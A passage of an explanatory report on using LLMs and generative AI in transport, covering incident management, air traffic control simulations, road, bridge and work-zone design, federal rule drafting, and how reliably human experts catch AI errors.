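A motorway control room has more routine work and better records to test against. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs using thousands of past reports from Autostrade per l'Italia, an Italian motorway operator. In the first, GPT-4o mini made the decisions itself, with similar past incidents and relevant parts of a 600-page manual in its prompt. In the second, an LLM translated the control room operator's description into structured data, an optimiser chose the actions, such as calling the police or closing a lane, and an LLM translated the result back into ordinary language.

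The optimiser looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The cost of each action is

c = T + penalty / n

Here T is the time the action takes, n is how often operators took it in the same situation, and the penalty is the average time of an action. Suppose the penalty is 10 minutes. An action that takes 5 minutes but appears only once in the records counts as 15 minutes, while one that takes 12 minutes and appears 100 times counts as 12.1. Other things being equal, the optimiser picks the slower, familiar action. This is sensible caution when there is little evidence, but the system also tends to repeat operators' habits and avoid measures they rarely needed.

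Cercola and colleagues compared both designs' actions with the manual on 300 incidents, and both did well. When they changed details that should not have affected the response, the LLM that decided alone changed its actions more often than the version with the optimiser. Consistency is useful in a control room, but if the optimiser matches a new crash to the wrong past crash, it will consistently give the wrong response.

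The scoring was also lenient, because it measured how similar the proposed actions were to the manual's wording and ignored their order. A plan to send a crew into a lane before closing it could score as well as a plan to close the lane first.

*ExpressMind* (2026) describes a language model for expressway operations and uses another LLM to grade incident plans. The criteria include whether a plan covers the incident, its cause, the response and an evaluation in that order, and whether it uses the correct professional terms. A fluent plan for the wrong carriageway could satisfy both of these criteria. Li and colleagues make the general point that agreement with a reference plan does not show how quickly a real road would clear. To find that out, an agency would need to compare the model's plans with what happened after real incidents.

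### What air traffic experiments add

Air traffic researchers have given LLMs more authority, though only in simulation. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun created 120 conflicts, each with two to four aircraft that would collide unless someone intervened. An LLM agent could look up the aircraft's positions, issue changes of course or altitude, and check the result. Some set-ups divided the work among a planner, an executor and a verifier. Some also had an "experience library", a searchable record of earlier conflicts and which instructions had helped.

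| Set-up | GPT-4o: resolved / collisions | Llama3-70B: resolved / collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 112 / 4 | 62 / 13 |
| One agent with library | 119 / 0 | 91 / 6 |
| Three kinds of agent | 116 / 4 | 115 / 2 |
| Three kinds of agent with library | 116 / 4 | 115 / 2 |

In the remaining cases, the aircraft came closer than the rules allow but did not collide. The best set-up, a single GPT-4o agent with the library, resolved all but one of the 120 conflicts. That is impressive for a model that is now old, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4.6 percent. The library also held 110 documents "out of a possible 120", which suggests it came from the same conflicts as the test. If so, the agent could look up a solution to the problem it was given.

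Some of the failures have close parallels on the road. In one, the Llama planner put two aircraft 500 feet apart and wrongly described the gap as more than the required 2,000 feet. A simple numerical comparison would have caught the mistake. In another, the verifier acted before an aircraft had finished a 4,000-foot altitude change, and directed two aircraft to climb towards each other. At the sixth step of the chain, a model could make the same error by revising a diversion before drivers have responded to the last one.

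Andriuškevičius and Sun improved the prompts and reran the failed conflicts. The single GPT-4o agents then resolved all the conflicts they had failed before, but the three-agent Llama set-up without the library went from two collisions to four. Because the researchers reran only the failures, it is unclear whether the new prompts would fail on any conflicts that the old ones had resolved.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a more cautious agent that simulates every candidate instruction before issuing it, allowing for uncertainty in the aircraft's speed, and chooses among predefined routes. A road agency could similarly limit a model to diversions that engineers have already approved and simulate the queue before changing the signs.

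Other researchers keep the LLM away from live control. For *CHATATC*, Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 86,842 notices about American ground delay programmes, which hold flights at their departure airports when the destination cannot take them all. They trained versions of GPT-4 for individual airports, each on the 500 longest notices. The model could retrieve the reason for a past programme or its arrival rate. But when they asked for the longest maximum delay at San Francisco, its output was 784 minutes, while a manual search found 1,444. A database query would have found the right answer, provided all the notices were in the database.

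Abdulhak and colleagues limit the tool to planning they call non-safety-critical, because it can hallucinate and its answers are hard to verify. Max Li, who leads the project, later told the journalist Keith Button that it still sometimes gave wrong answers and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the US Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation, doubted that the tool was needed, since he considers these programmes fairly easy to write.

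The label "non-safety-critical" is reasonable for this use because a traffic manager still writes the plan, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart if the plan lets too many flights depart. Drivers sent on a bad diversion have no such protection. Once the message is on the sign, the mistake may go unnoticed until a firefighter comes across a line of stationary cars.

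## Can it design roads, structures and work zones, or write the rules for them?

Generative AI can draft work-zone plans, street designs and regulations, but in tests it has left out measures that engineers had chosen, added others that they had not, and invented reasons for measures. Unlike an operator, who has minutes to check a diversion, engineers usually have weeks or months to find such mistakes, but contractors will build any that the engineers miss.

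In the ring road example, a sign that was wrong for 20 minutes diverted 400 vehicles. If a rural road carries 5,000 vehicles a day, about 55 million will drive round a badly designed curve on it in 30 years. The crashes may happen years apart, and police may attribute each one to speeding or rain. At Fox River Grove, a train hit a school bus six years after a road widening left too little room for the bus to clear the tracks.

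### A curve that is too tight

Suppose a county rebuilds a curve on a road where drivers travel at 50 mph, and an engineer asks an LLM for a design. American engineers calculate the minimum radius with this formula:

R = V² / (15 × (e + f))

Here R is the radius in feet, V is the speed in mph, e is the tilt of the road towards the inside of the curve, as a decimal, and f is the sideways friction the design standard allows for at that speed. With a tilt of 6 percent and a friction value of 0.14, the radius is 2,500 / (15 × 0.20) = 833 feet.

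The model has to get the speed from site data and the other two values from the standard. If any of these is wrong, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong radius. If it takes 45 mph from an old report, the friction value becomes 0.15 and the radius comes out at 643 feet. If it has the right speed but copies an 8 percent tilt from the manual of a state with milder winters, it gets 758 feet.

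The radius then determines much of the drawing, including how much land the county buys and which trees it clears so that drivers can see ahead. All the sheets will be consistent, so checking them against each other will not reveal the mistake. A reviewer who repeats the calculation with the listed inputs will also get 643 feet. The engineer who signs the design, and is legally responsible for it, will find the error only by comparing the 45 mph with a speed survey. After the engineer signs, the contractor builds the curve as drawn, and the final inspection confirms that it matches the drawing.

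At 50 mph, a driver on the finished curve needs sideways friction of about 0.20 instead of 0.14. The standard leaves a generous margin, so most drivers will get round in dry weather, but some might not on a wet road with worn tyres.

Mistakes in the dimensions of a bridge can matter even more. For a beam that rests on a support at each end and carries an evenly spread load, the greatest bending moment is

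M = wL² / 8

where w is the load per foot and L is the span. If a model reads a span of 60 feet from an old drawing and the real span is 66, the beam will have to resist 21 percent more bending than the design assumed, because (66/60)² = 1.21. The safety factors in design codes may absorb that, but they are there for overloaded lorries and weak materials.

Tests of structural design need to separate errors by their consequences. A model could lose the same number of marks for an oversized beam, which wastes steel, as for an undersized one, which may collapse. The best system in Han and colleagues' benchmark earned under half the marks on ten structural jobs. That is a poor result on a small sample, but an average score doesn't show how many designs were dangerous. Da and colleagues suggest combining generative models with simulation for transport planning. The equivalent in bridge design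 would be to combine them with a structural analysis program, which would calculate the bending correctly for the span the model gave it, even if that span was wrong.

### Drafting work-zone plans in Wisconsin

Crashes in American work zones killed 899 people in 2023, according to *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans*. For this study, researchers collected 843 transportation management plans that Wisconsin engineers wrote between 2019 and 2025. They used the plans to train six open models. Each had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an institution's own computers.

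Each model received a description of the project, the road and its traffic, and wrote the rest of the plan. The researchers set aside a tenth of the material for testing and compared the models' drafts with what the engineers had written.

Training made the drafts read much more like real plans. The models' average scores on four metrics of matching wording rose from between 9 and 14 out of 100 to between 53 and 56. They were less successful at choosing the right measures, such as a lane closure or a temporary barrier. The table shows the range across the six trained models.

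| Part of the plan | Share of the engineers' choices that the model found | Share of the model's choices that the engineers had made |
|---|---|---|
| Work-zone measures | 35–40% | 26–33% |
| Public information | 52–63% | 45–55% |
| Incident management | 48–65% | 48–56% |

The models proposed too many measures and also missed many that the engineers had chosen. If an engineer's plan contained ten work-zone measures, a model with the best score for finding them would propose about 13, of which four would match. The engineer would have to delete or justify the nine extra measures and notice the six missing ones, which is harder because they aren't on the page.

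A simple template might have done better than the best model on incident management. An emergency response plan and coordination with emergency responders made up 95.3 percent of the engineers' choices in that part. If the test plans resembled the rest, a template that always listed both would have covered about 95 percent of the engineers' choices, compared with 65 percent for the best model.

One bad draft was for a project where the engineers had chosen a shoulder closure, workers with flags to let traffic through one lane at a time, and two kinds of sign, at a total cost of $2,500. The model left out the shoulder closure and added a full road closure, at $50,000. Its explanations referred to culvert replacement, three stages of work and an attached sheet with the details. According to the researchers, the input did not support them. The model may have proposed a full closure because full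 closures were among the most common measures in the old plans.

An unnecessary full closure protects workers but sends traffic, including ambulances, onto other roads. Leaving out a needed shoulder closure puts workers beside moving vehicles. The models also wrote each part of the plan separately, so one part could close a road that the incident plan relies on for access.

The scores may make the drafts look worse than they were. In one large project, a model found 14 of 16 measures, and for one of the two it missed, "reduced lane widths", it had proposed "reduced shoulder width". Two good engineers might also choose different measures for the same job, and no practitioners judged the drafts. Much larger models would probably do better, but the study did not test any.

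The time saving is also uncertain. The models wrote a full draft in under two minutes on average, compared with the days or weeks that the researchers say a plan can take now. But much of that time is spent on senior engineers reviewing drafts and sending them back, and somebody would have to review the models' drafts too. The researchers removed the reviewers' comments from the training data, so the models learned from finished plans without seeing which mistakes the reviewers had corrected.

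### Simulated cyclists

*StreetDesignAI* (2026) presents a tool of the same name for designing cycle lanes. Eight of the 12 designers the researchers interviewed beforehand had already tried ChatGPT or similar tools. They found the advice generic, and one complained that it ignored the constraints designers face.

The tool starts with a street photograph and map data. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 12,400 street ratings from 427 cyclists scores the street for safety and comfort from the viewpoint of four kinds of cyclist, ranging from fearless riders to people who refuse to cycle. It also lists pros and cons for drivers. The designer then chooses a lane width, colour and barrier type. An image model edits the photograph to show these choices, and the language model scores the new picture.

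In the trial, 26 people used StreetDesignAI on one street and ChatGPT on another. Fourteen were practising professionals, four were academics and eight were students, although the University of Florida's *Engineer develops innovative approach to designing safer streets for cyclists* calls all of them transportation professionals. On a five-point scale, they rated StreetDesignAI 4.04 on average for helping them understand new perspectives, compared with 3.46 for ChatGPT. Their confidence in turning cyclists' needs into a design averaged 3.27 at the start, 3.81 after using ChatGPT and 4.19 after using StreetDesignAI.

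These figures measure the designers' opinions of the tool and of their own abilities. The researchers did not test whether the designs were safer, or compare the simulated scores with real cyclists' ratings of the same streets. More confidence helps only if the feedback is right, and some of it was wrong. One participant said the tool sometimes reported cycle lanes that weren't there, and another noticed mistakes about how much space was available. If the picture shows a street as wider than it is, the score applies to a design that won't fit the real street.

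One participant planned to get three of the four cyclist types above a score of 7 and then look for the cheapest design that achieved it. How much protection cyclists get would then depend on an untested score. The tool also doesn't simulate pedestrians, wheelchair users or children, so a designer could take space from the pavement for a cycle lane and see every score improve.

The tool seems better suited to early ideas, and several participants wanted to use it that way. One estimated that it cut an assessment from three or four hours to 30 minutes. Another, who is comfortable cycling on most roads, admitted forgetting how intimidating they can be for other people. Even if the scores are inaccurate, a designer can act on that reminder by asking nervous cyclists what they think of a road.

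### Synthetic crash records

Crash records help engineers decide which roads to rebuild and how. Synthetic records imitate real ones, and researchers use them to fill gaps or protect privacy. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) compared three synthetic sets with 110,001 real records of fatal American crashes. Classical statistical methods produced all three sets, so the results don't show how well an LLM or another generative AI model would do.

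One method, a Gaussian copula, reproduces the mix of values in each column and the rank correlations between columns. Another uses decision trees to fill in one column at a time, based on the columns it has already filled. As a control, Rafe and Das made a set by adding small random changes to real records.

Their test measures the gap between the real and synthetic records within each year. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" many times and measures the gap again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the original, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

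| Method | Weather, light, urban or rural, and injury, each tested alone | All columns together |
|---|---|---|
| Copula | Passed all four | Borderline (p = 0.105) |
| Decision trees | Failed all four | Failed (p < 0.001) |
| Real records with small changes | Passed all four | Passed (p = 0.825) |

The copula's result suggests that data can pass simple checks while the relationships between columns are wrong, but 0.105 is not a failure by the usual standard. The decision-tree records failed the simple checks as well. Rafe and Das argue that those records would pass a casual look at a bar chart, but that seems doubtful because the columns were off by 13 to 35 percent. Each test drew at most 1,000 records from each side, so a pass is fairly weak evidence.

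Suppose 400 of 1,000 real crashes happened in the dark and 200 on wet roads, including 150 that were both. A generator that gets each column right but loses the link between them will produce only about 80 crashes on dark, wet roads (0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000). A chart of either column would look right, but an engineer deciding whether to pay for road markings that stay visible on wet nights would see only about half the problem. A copula should preserve some of this link, but it relies on ranking, and weather categories such as fog and snow have no natural order.

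The decision trees produced too many records in the most common categories. This would make uncommon conditions look rarer than they are, and a designer might decide that an icy bridge deck was not worth treating.

Rafe and Das also asked four small language models 5,760 questions, varying the user's stated age, gender, race and location. These details changed the answers most on congestion pricing and least on driving in bad weather. If an agency used a chatbot to explain a proposed road charge, residents might get different accounts of the same scheme. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two AI judges that scored the answers often disagreed. The index used to measure the effect also includes differences caused by random variation between answers.

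### Drafting federal rules with Gemini

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) plans to use a version of Google's Gemini to draft safety regulations. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, revealed the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. DOT's rules include those for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals.

One person who attended a December 2025 demonstration for more than 100 employees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. This was a sales estimate, and nobody has published a test to support it. The presenter had Gemini draft a proposed rule on a topic from the audience. According to one staff member, the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. Most of the risk lies in that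 text, even though it may be a small share of the pages.

The presenter showed little concern about hallucinations and said staff would deal with them. In January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for White House review within 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect or even very good.

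Some staff objected that rule-writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court cases, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One employee called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people to check the drafts.

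There is a reasonable case for the plan, because complex rules can take years to write and a safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. Some of the researchers ProPublica consulted thought AI could save time as a closely supervised research assistant. For example, a model could look for clauses that contradict each other, and an expert could check each contradiction it found.

DOT did not answer ProPublica's questions, and later comments from its officials concern uses of AI other than writing rules. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, a technology official argued that people would have to leave the loop in some kinds of work, such as inspections of trucking companies, where software agents could request documents. Smith (2026), in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*, reported that Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said in July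 that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest tens of thousands of public comments.

It is unclear how far the drafting has gone. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January. The Treasury has also reported a tool that picks out regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Most of the rulemaking uses described in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* involve public comments. Former officials warn there that courts may overturn the resulting rules.

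### How one wrong rule reaches every design

When a crew closes a lane, a slanting line of cones called a taper guides drivers into the next lane. The American national manual, which DOT's highway agency issues, gives two formulas for the taper's length in feet. At 45 mph or more, the length is the width of the closed lane in feet multiplied by the speed in mph. At 40 mph or less, it is the width multiplied by the square of the speed and divided by 60.

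For a 12-foot lane at 45 mph, the taper should be 12 × 45 = 540 feet long. If an AI-drafted revision moved the boundary between the formulas to 50 mph, the low-speed formula would apply at 45 mph and give 12 × 45² / 60 = 405 feet. Drivers would have about two seconds less to merge, and the error would be hard to notice because 50 mph is a plausible boundary.

A model that makes this mistake in one plan shortens the taper in one work zone, but the same mistake in the manual could shorten it at every new lane closure on a 45 mph road. Software companies would build the formula into their products, and an LLM with a search tool would cite the new clause accurately. Checking plans against the manual would not reveal the error, because a reviewer would approve a 405-foot taper as compliant and might question a correct 540-foot one as longer than necessary. To find the error, someone would have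 to compare the new rule with the previous edition or with research on how drivers merge.

The public gets a chance to do that because American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. An experienced work-zone contractor might well notice the change. But if 20,000 people comment and a model sorts their letters by theme, the contractor's warning could be filed under a general heading such as "work-zone safety", and the engineer responsible for the formula might never read it. Outsiders may also struggle to learn how a model handled the comments. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that private contractors develop many of the government's AI systems, and that federal purchases often lack a thorough transparency audit.

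Courts offer some protection after a rule takes effect. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that judges can set aside a rule that rests on factual or logical errors, and suggests that advocates search new DOT rules closely for such errors. But someone has to find the error and sue, and a changed speed threshold is easy to overlook in a document hundreds of pages long.

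Correcting the rule would normally take another round of rulemaking. Crews could then set out longer tapers at their next job. If the error had been in the minimum curve radius, any curves built to the wrong radius would stay that way until somebody paid to rebuild them.

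## How reliably do experts catch the errors?

Caltrans, Miovision's customers and the rule writers at the US Department of Transportation all rely on a qualified person to catch bad AI output before anyone uses it. In experiments, reviewers catch many errors but far from all of them, and experts sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which traffic engineers or control-room operators checked AI-generated plans containing a known number of errors. The closest evidence comes from engineering students, pilots and air traffic controllers, and the best measurements come from medicine. A doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis is in much the same position as an engineer reviewing a suggested timing plan, although the engineer has the advantage that anyone with the right inputs can recalculate a yellow time.

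### What happens when the advice is wrong

*VArsity* (2025) describes an exercise in which 30 power-engineering students looked for mistakes in a calculation by ChatGPT o1, since surpassed by newer models. Eleven students found all three mistakes, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56 percent. Licensed engineers would probably do better, but they would not normally be doing an exercise in finding errors. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know what to do next.

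Experienced professionals make similar mistakes with older kinds of automation. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that air traffic controllers did significantly worse at their main task when the automation was imperfect.

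Four more recent experiments put numbers on the problem:

- The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust.
- *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wanted to.
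- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate and could change their minds.
- Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, had 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point identify aircraft, then showed them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

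| People | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced, and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least |
| Doctors | 3 of 6 cases, for half the doctors | Average score of 73.3 percent, against 84.9 for doctors who got only correct advice |
| Pathology experts | Share not reported here | In 560 assessments, the AI overturned 38 correct judgements and corrected 29 wrong ones |
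| Cadets and public | About half | Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, the public in 9 percent |

The results vary so much partly because the studies counted different things. The 38 overturned judgements are 7 percent of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The figures for the cadets and the public also appear to cover trials with correct advice, so the share of wrong advice they accepted would be roughly twice as high. In the doctors' trial, the 73.3 percent average includes three cases with correct advice. If the doctors did as well on those as the other group did, they scored only about 62 percent on the three with wrong advice. Only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

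The pathology experts and the cadets also recorded a judgement before they saw any advice, which may have made them harder to sway.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that resembled their own. Three of the nine also used experts and realistic tasks, and they found a much weaker effect. These results are reassuring for a signal engineer who has known a junction for ten years, but less so for one covering a colleague's district during the holidays.

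### Time, effort and explanations

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI overturned correct judgements equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in 280 assessments in each case, but the mistakes were larger under time pressure. If an engineer in a hurry behaved the same way, about as many bad clearance intervals would get through, but some would be further from the correct value.

The effort of correcting an error seems to matter more. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewing suggested labels were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the machine more as its output gets harder to verify. Approving a signal timing plan may take one click, while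 checking its yellow times may mean finding a speed survey in another department's files.

Checking also takes time from other work. Aircraft came too close together over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 even though an automated conflict detector was working as designed. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, suggest that controllers who examine the conflicts the tool flags have less time to look for others. Similarly, an operator correcting an AI-drafted incident report might miss a second crash on another camera.

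There is only weak evidence that explaining a model's answers helps experts catch its errors, though suppliers often offer explanations as the remedy. Stein cites a large randomised study in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations accompanied the model's answers, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about each of ten patients. Some saw an algorithm's prediction, some saw notes on the relevant data, and some saw both. Performance collapsed when the prediction was badly wrong, even when the accompanying notes did not support it.

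A model's explanation often repeats its mistake. If a model calculates a yellow-light time using 35 mph on a road where people drive at 45, its explanation could describe every step correctly and the time would still be wrong. The only useful part of that explanation is the 35 mph figure, because the engineer can compare it with a speed survey.

A warning about a particular answer may help more than an explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured rating of each answer, averaged from three different families of language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The true gain could be from about 1 to 14 points, and a green rating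 on a wrong answer might make doctors' decisions worse.

### Why careful people miss a wrong number

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Stein separates two kinds of error it causes. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, such as a detour under a low bridge, or may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a crash cluster missing from a safety digest. Good systems can make both errors more likely, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. If one plan in 50 has a dangerous error and an engineer reviews ten a day, the engineer will see no dangerous errors on about four working days out of five. After a few months, the engineer will probably be checking less carefully than on the first day.

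People who are confident with technology can still miss an AI system's errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a wrong grade. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were less likely to correct it if they believed an AI system had given it. When it was too lenient, this belief made little difference. One of the researchers thinks people take strictness as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. In road design, reviewers might similarly fail to question an unnecessary full closure because it looks cautious.

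Fluent writing may also lead reviewers to miss errors. A reviewer who receives a well-organised memo with a timing sheet attached may spend the hour improving the memo instead of checking whether it is right. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that assured language makes people more trusting, but found no study that tested this directly. Experts can also be misled without fluent writing, as the radiologists made serious errors when shown only a suggested category.

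Engineers can also lose the skill they need for checking. If a model calculates every clearance interval, a new engineer may never learn what a reasonable one looks like for a steep road with many lorries. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, warns that controllers may get worse at resolving conflicts by hand, which they would have to do if the AI failed, and discusses simulator training as a way to keep the skill. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, give infrastructure operators a similar warning. These predictions are reasonable, but none of these bodies reports measurements of how quickly the skill fades.

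Volume may be the most serious of these problems, because training cannot fix it. A model can easily produce more plans than an agency's engineers have time to check. If an agency generates 1,000 timing plans and a proper check of each takes 40 minutes, checking them all would take 667 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work for one engineer. If managers want the plans in use within four weeks, that engineer has less than ten minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that human approval of every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput".

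### How many errors get past two checks?

Suppose 20 of those 1,000 plans contain a dangerous error, and the engineer catches 80 percent of them. The number left is

20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4

The agency adds a second check that catches 90 percent of errors. If the second check is just as likely to catch an error the engineer missed as any other error, the number left is

20 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.4

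An average of 0.4 means two dangerous plans in every five batches of 1,000. That would be a great improvement, but it depends on the two checks failing for unrelated reasons, and often they won't. Suppose all four of the missed errors come from an out-of-date speed survey. If the second check uses the same survey, all four plans will pass, however good that check is at catching other mistakes.

| Second check | Dangerous plans left |
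|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Catches 90%, with misses unrelated to the engineer's | 0.4 on average |
| Catches 90% of these same 20, but misses two that the engineer also missed | 2 |
| Catches 90% in earlier tests, but uses the wrong survey behind all four missed errors | 4 |

The last two rows differ because a catch rate applies only to the errors it was measured on. A check that caught 18 of these 20 errors could miss no more than two. But an agency usually knows how a check performed on last year's errors, which may have had other causes.

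The repeated inspections at Fox River Grove failed in a similar way, because they compared the signals with a program that was itself wrong.

The second check may be another language model. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, a paper on AI advice for air traffic controllers, Hildebrandt (2026) points out that agents built on the same model are likely to make the same systematic errors, so a useful second opinion may need a different model as well as different data.

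A second person can also make the first less careful. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, and warns that each reviewer may assume somebody else has checked. If the first engineer catches only 60 percent of the errors as a result, eight reach the second check instead of four. Even if the two engineers' misses are unrelated, 0.8 errors then get through, twice as many as before.

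### What makes a review work?

An engineer's most useful check is to recalculate the critical values from source data, such as the speed survey, before looking at the model's inputs. The cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar check for machinery, where staff can compare an AI system's output with a separate sensor. In a control room, that sensor might be a camera pointed at the lane listed as closed in the incident report. But recalculation depends on the reviewer's own understanding, as shown by the student who independently reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT.

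It also helps if experts form a judgement before seeing the model's answer. Stein would require this only for the findings that matter most to safety, because it is slow. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Recommendations* that withholding a recommendation until people have made an initial decision encourages them to engage with the problem, but that users dislike it and get no help while they are thinking.

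Zhang and colleagues tested a way around this problem with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport for a diverted flight. One version of their software recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. Another made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. This continuous support helped pilots consider factors that weren't in the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. A traffic management centre could try the same approach by marking low bridges, schools and current roadworks on the operator's map all day. The operator would then already have some idea of which roads to avoid when a model proposes a diversion.

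An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Somebody changes a few values in a sample of plans, sends them for review along with the rest, and makes sure that none of the altered plans reaches a controller. Stein recommends such blind tests, and suggests tracking how often reviewers modify the AI's output, since a falling rate may mean that they have stopped checking it. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers find 16 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere between about 58 and 92 percent. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. A yellow time of 36 seconds is obviously wrong, but to catch one of 3.6 seconds on a 45 mph road, a reviewer has to look up the speed. Stein also wants staff to do some reviews without AI, so that they keep the skill.

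These measures only help if the engineer is able to refuse. Stein cites evidence that people make fewer automation errors when they feel personally accountable, and that following a procedure does not give the same protection. He therefore recommends making one named person responsible for each approved finding, and protecting people who disagree with the AI from schedule pressure and damage to their reputation. An engineer whose manager counts approved plans per week has formal authority to reject a plan, but doing so counts against them. The rule writers with a 30-day target for drafts could be in a similar position.

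### Is expert review worth the delay?

The best support for the view that expert review is indispensable comes from cardiology. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of a model's responses. When the cardiologist was in charge, the cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true rate may be higher, but they clearly removed some dangerous statements. In transport, the case for expert review is strongest where the engineer has information the model lacks, such as where the care home is. An engineer who has only the model's summary can contribute much less.

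Critics reply that review gives false comfort. Stein makes a similar point, writing that a signature at the end of an AI workflow is not the same as "substantive human review". His example is the American Patriot missile crews who, in 2003, trusted the system's wrong classification of two friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Their training had put too little emphasis on checking the system independently. But this is an argument against poor review, since removing the crews would not have saved the aircraft.

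The study of biased advice gives a rough idea of when an AI adviser does more harm than good. Accurate advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, and biased advice lowered it by 11.3. If a share p of the advice is wrong, and each piece of wrong advice does as much harm as in the study, the AI helps on average as long as

p < gain / (gain + loss)

The limit is about 20 percent with a gain of 2.9 points and about 28 percent with a gain of 4.4. Many models now do better than that on narrow tasks. But the calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. A model could raise engineers' average accuracy and still cause a death if it made them slightly better at setting green times but slightly worse at setting clearance intervals.

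One can also argue that review is too slow and that experts are not as good as they think. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the airliner down. In the researchers' own experiment, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If an engineer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 980 sound plans in the earlier example, 49 junctions keep their old timings, some of which will be unsafe for today's traffic.

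A slow review leaves existing dangerous junctions uncorrected for longer. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 junctions currently have a dangerous clearance interval, which a new plan would correct. A slow review covers ten junctions a week and misses four dangerous errors in the new plans, while a quick one covers 50 a week and misses eight. Each missed error stays in place for four years (208 weeks). The table shows the total number of weeks that all the junctions spend with a dangerous interval.

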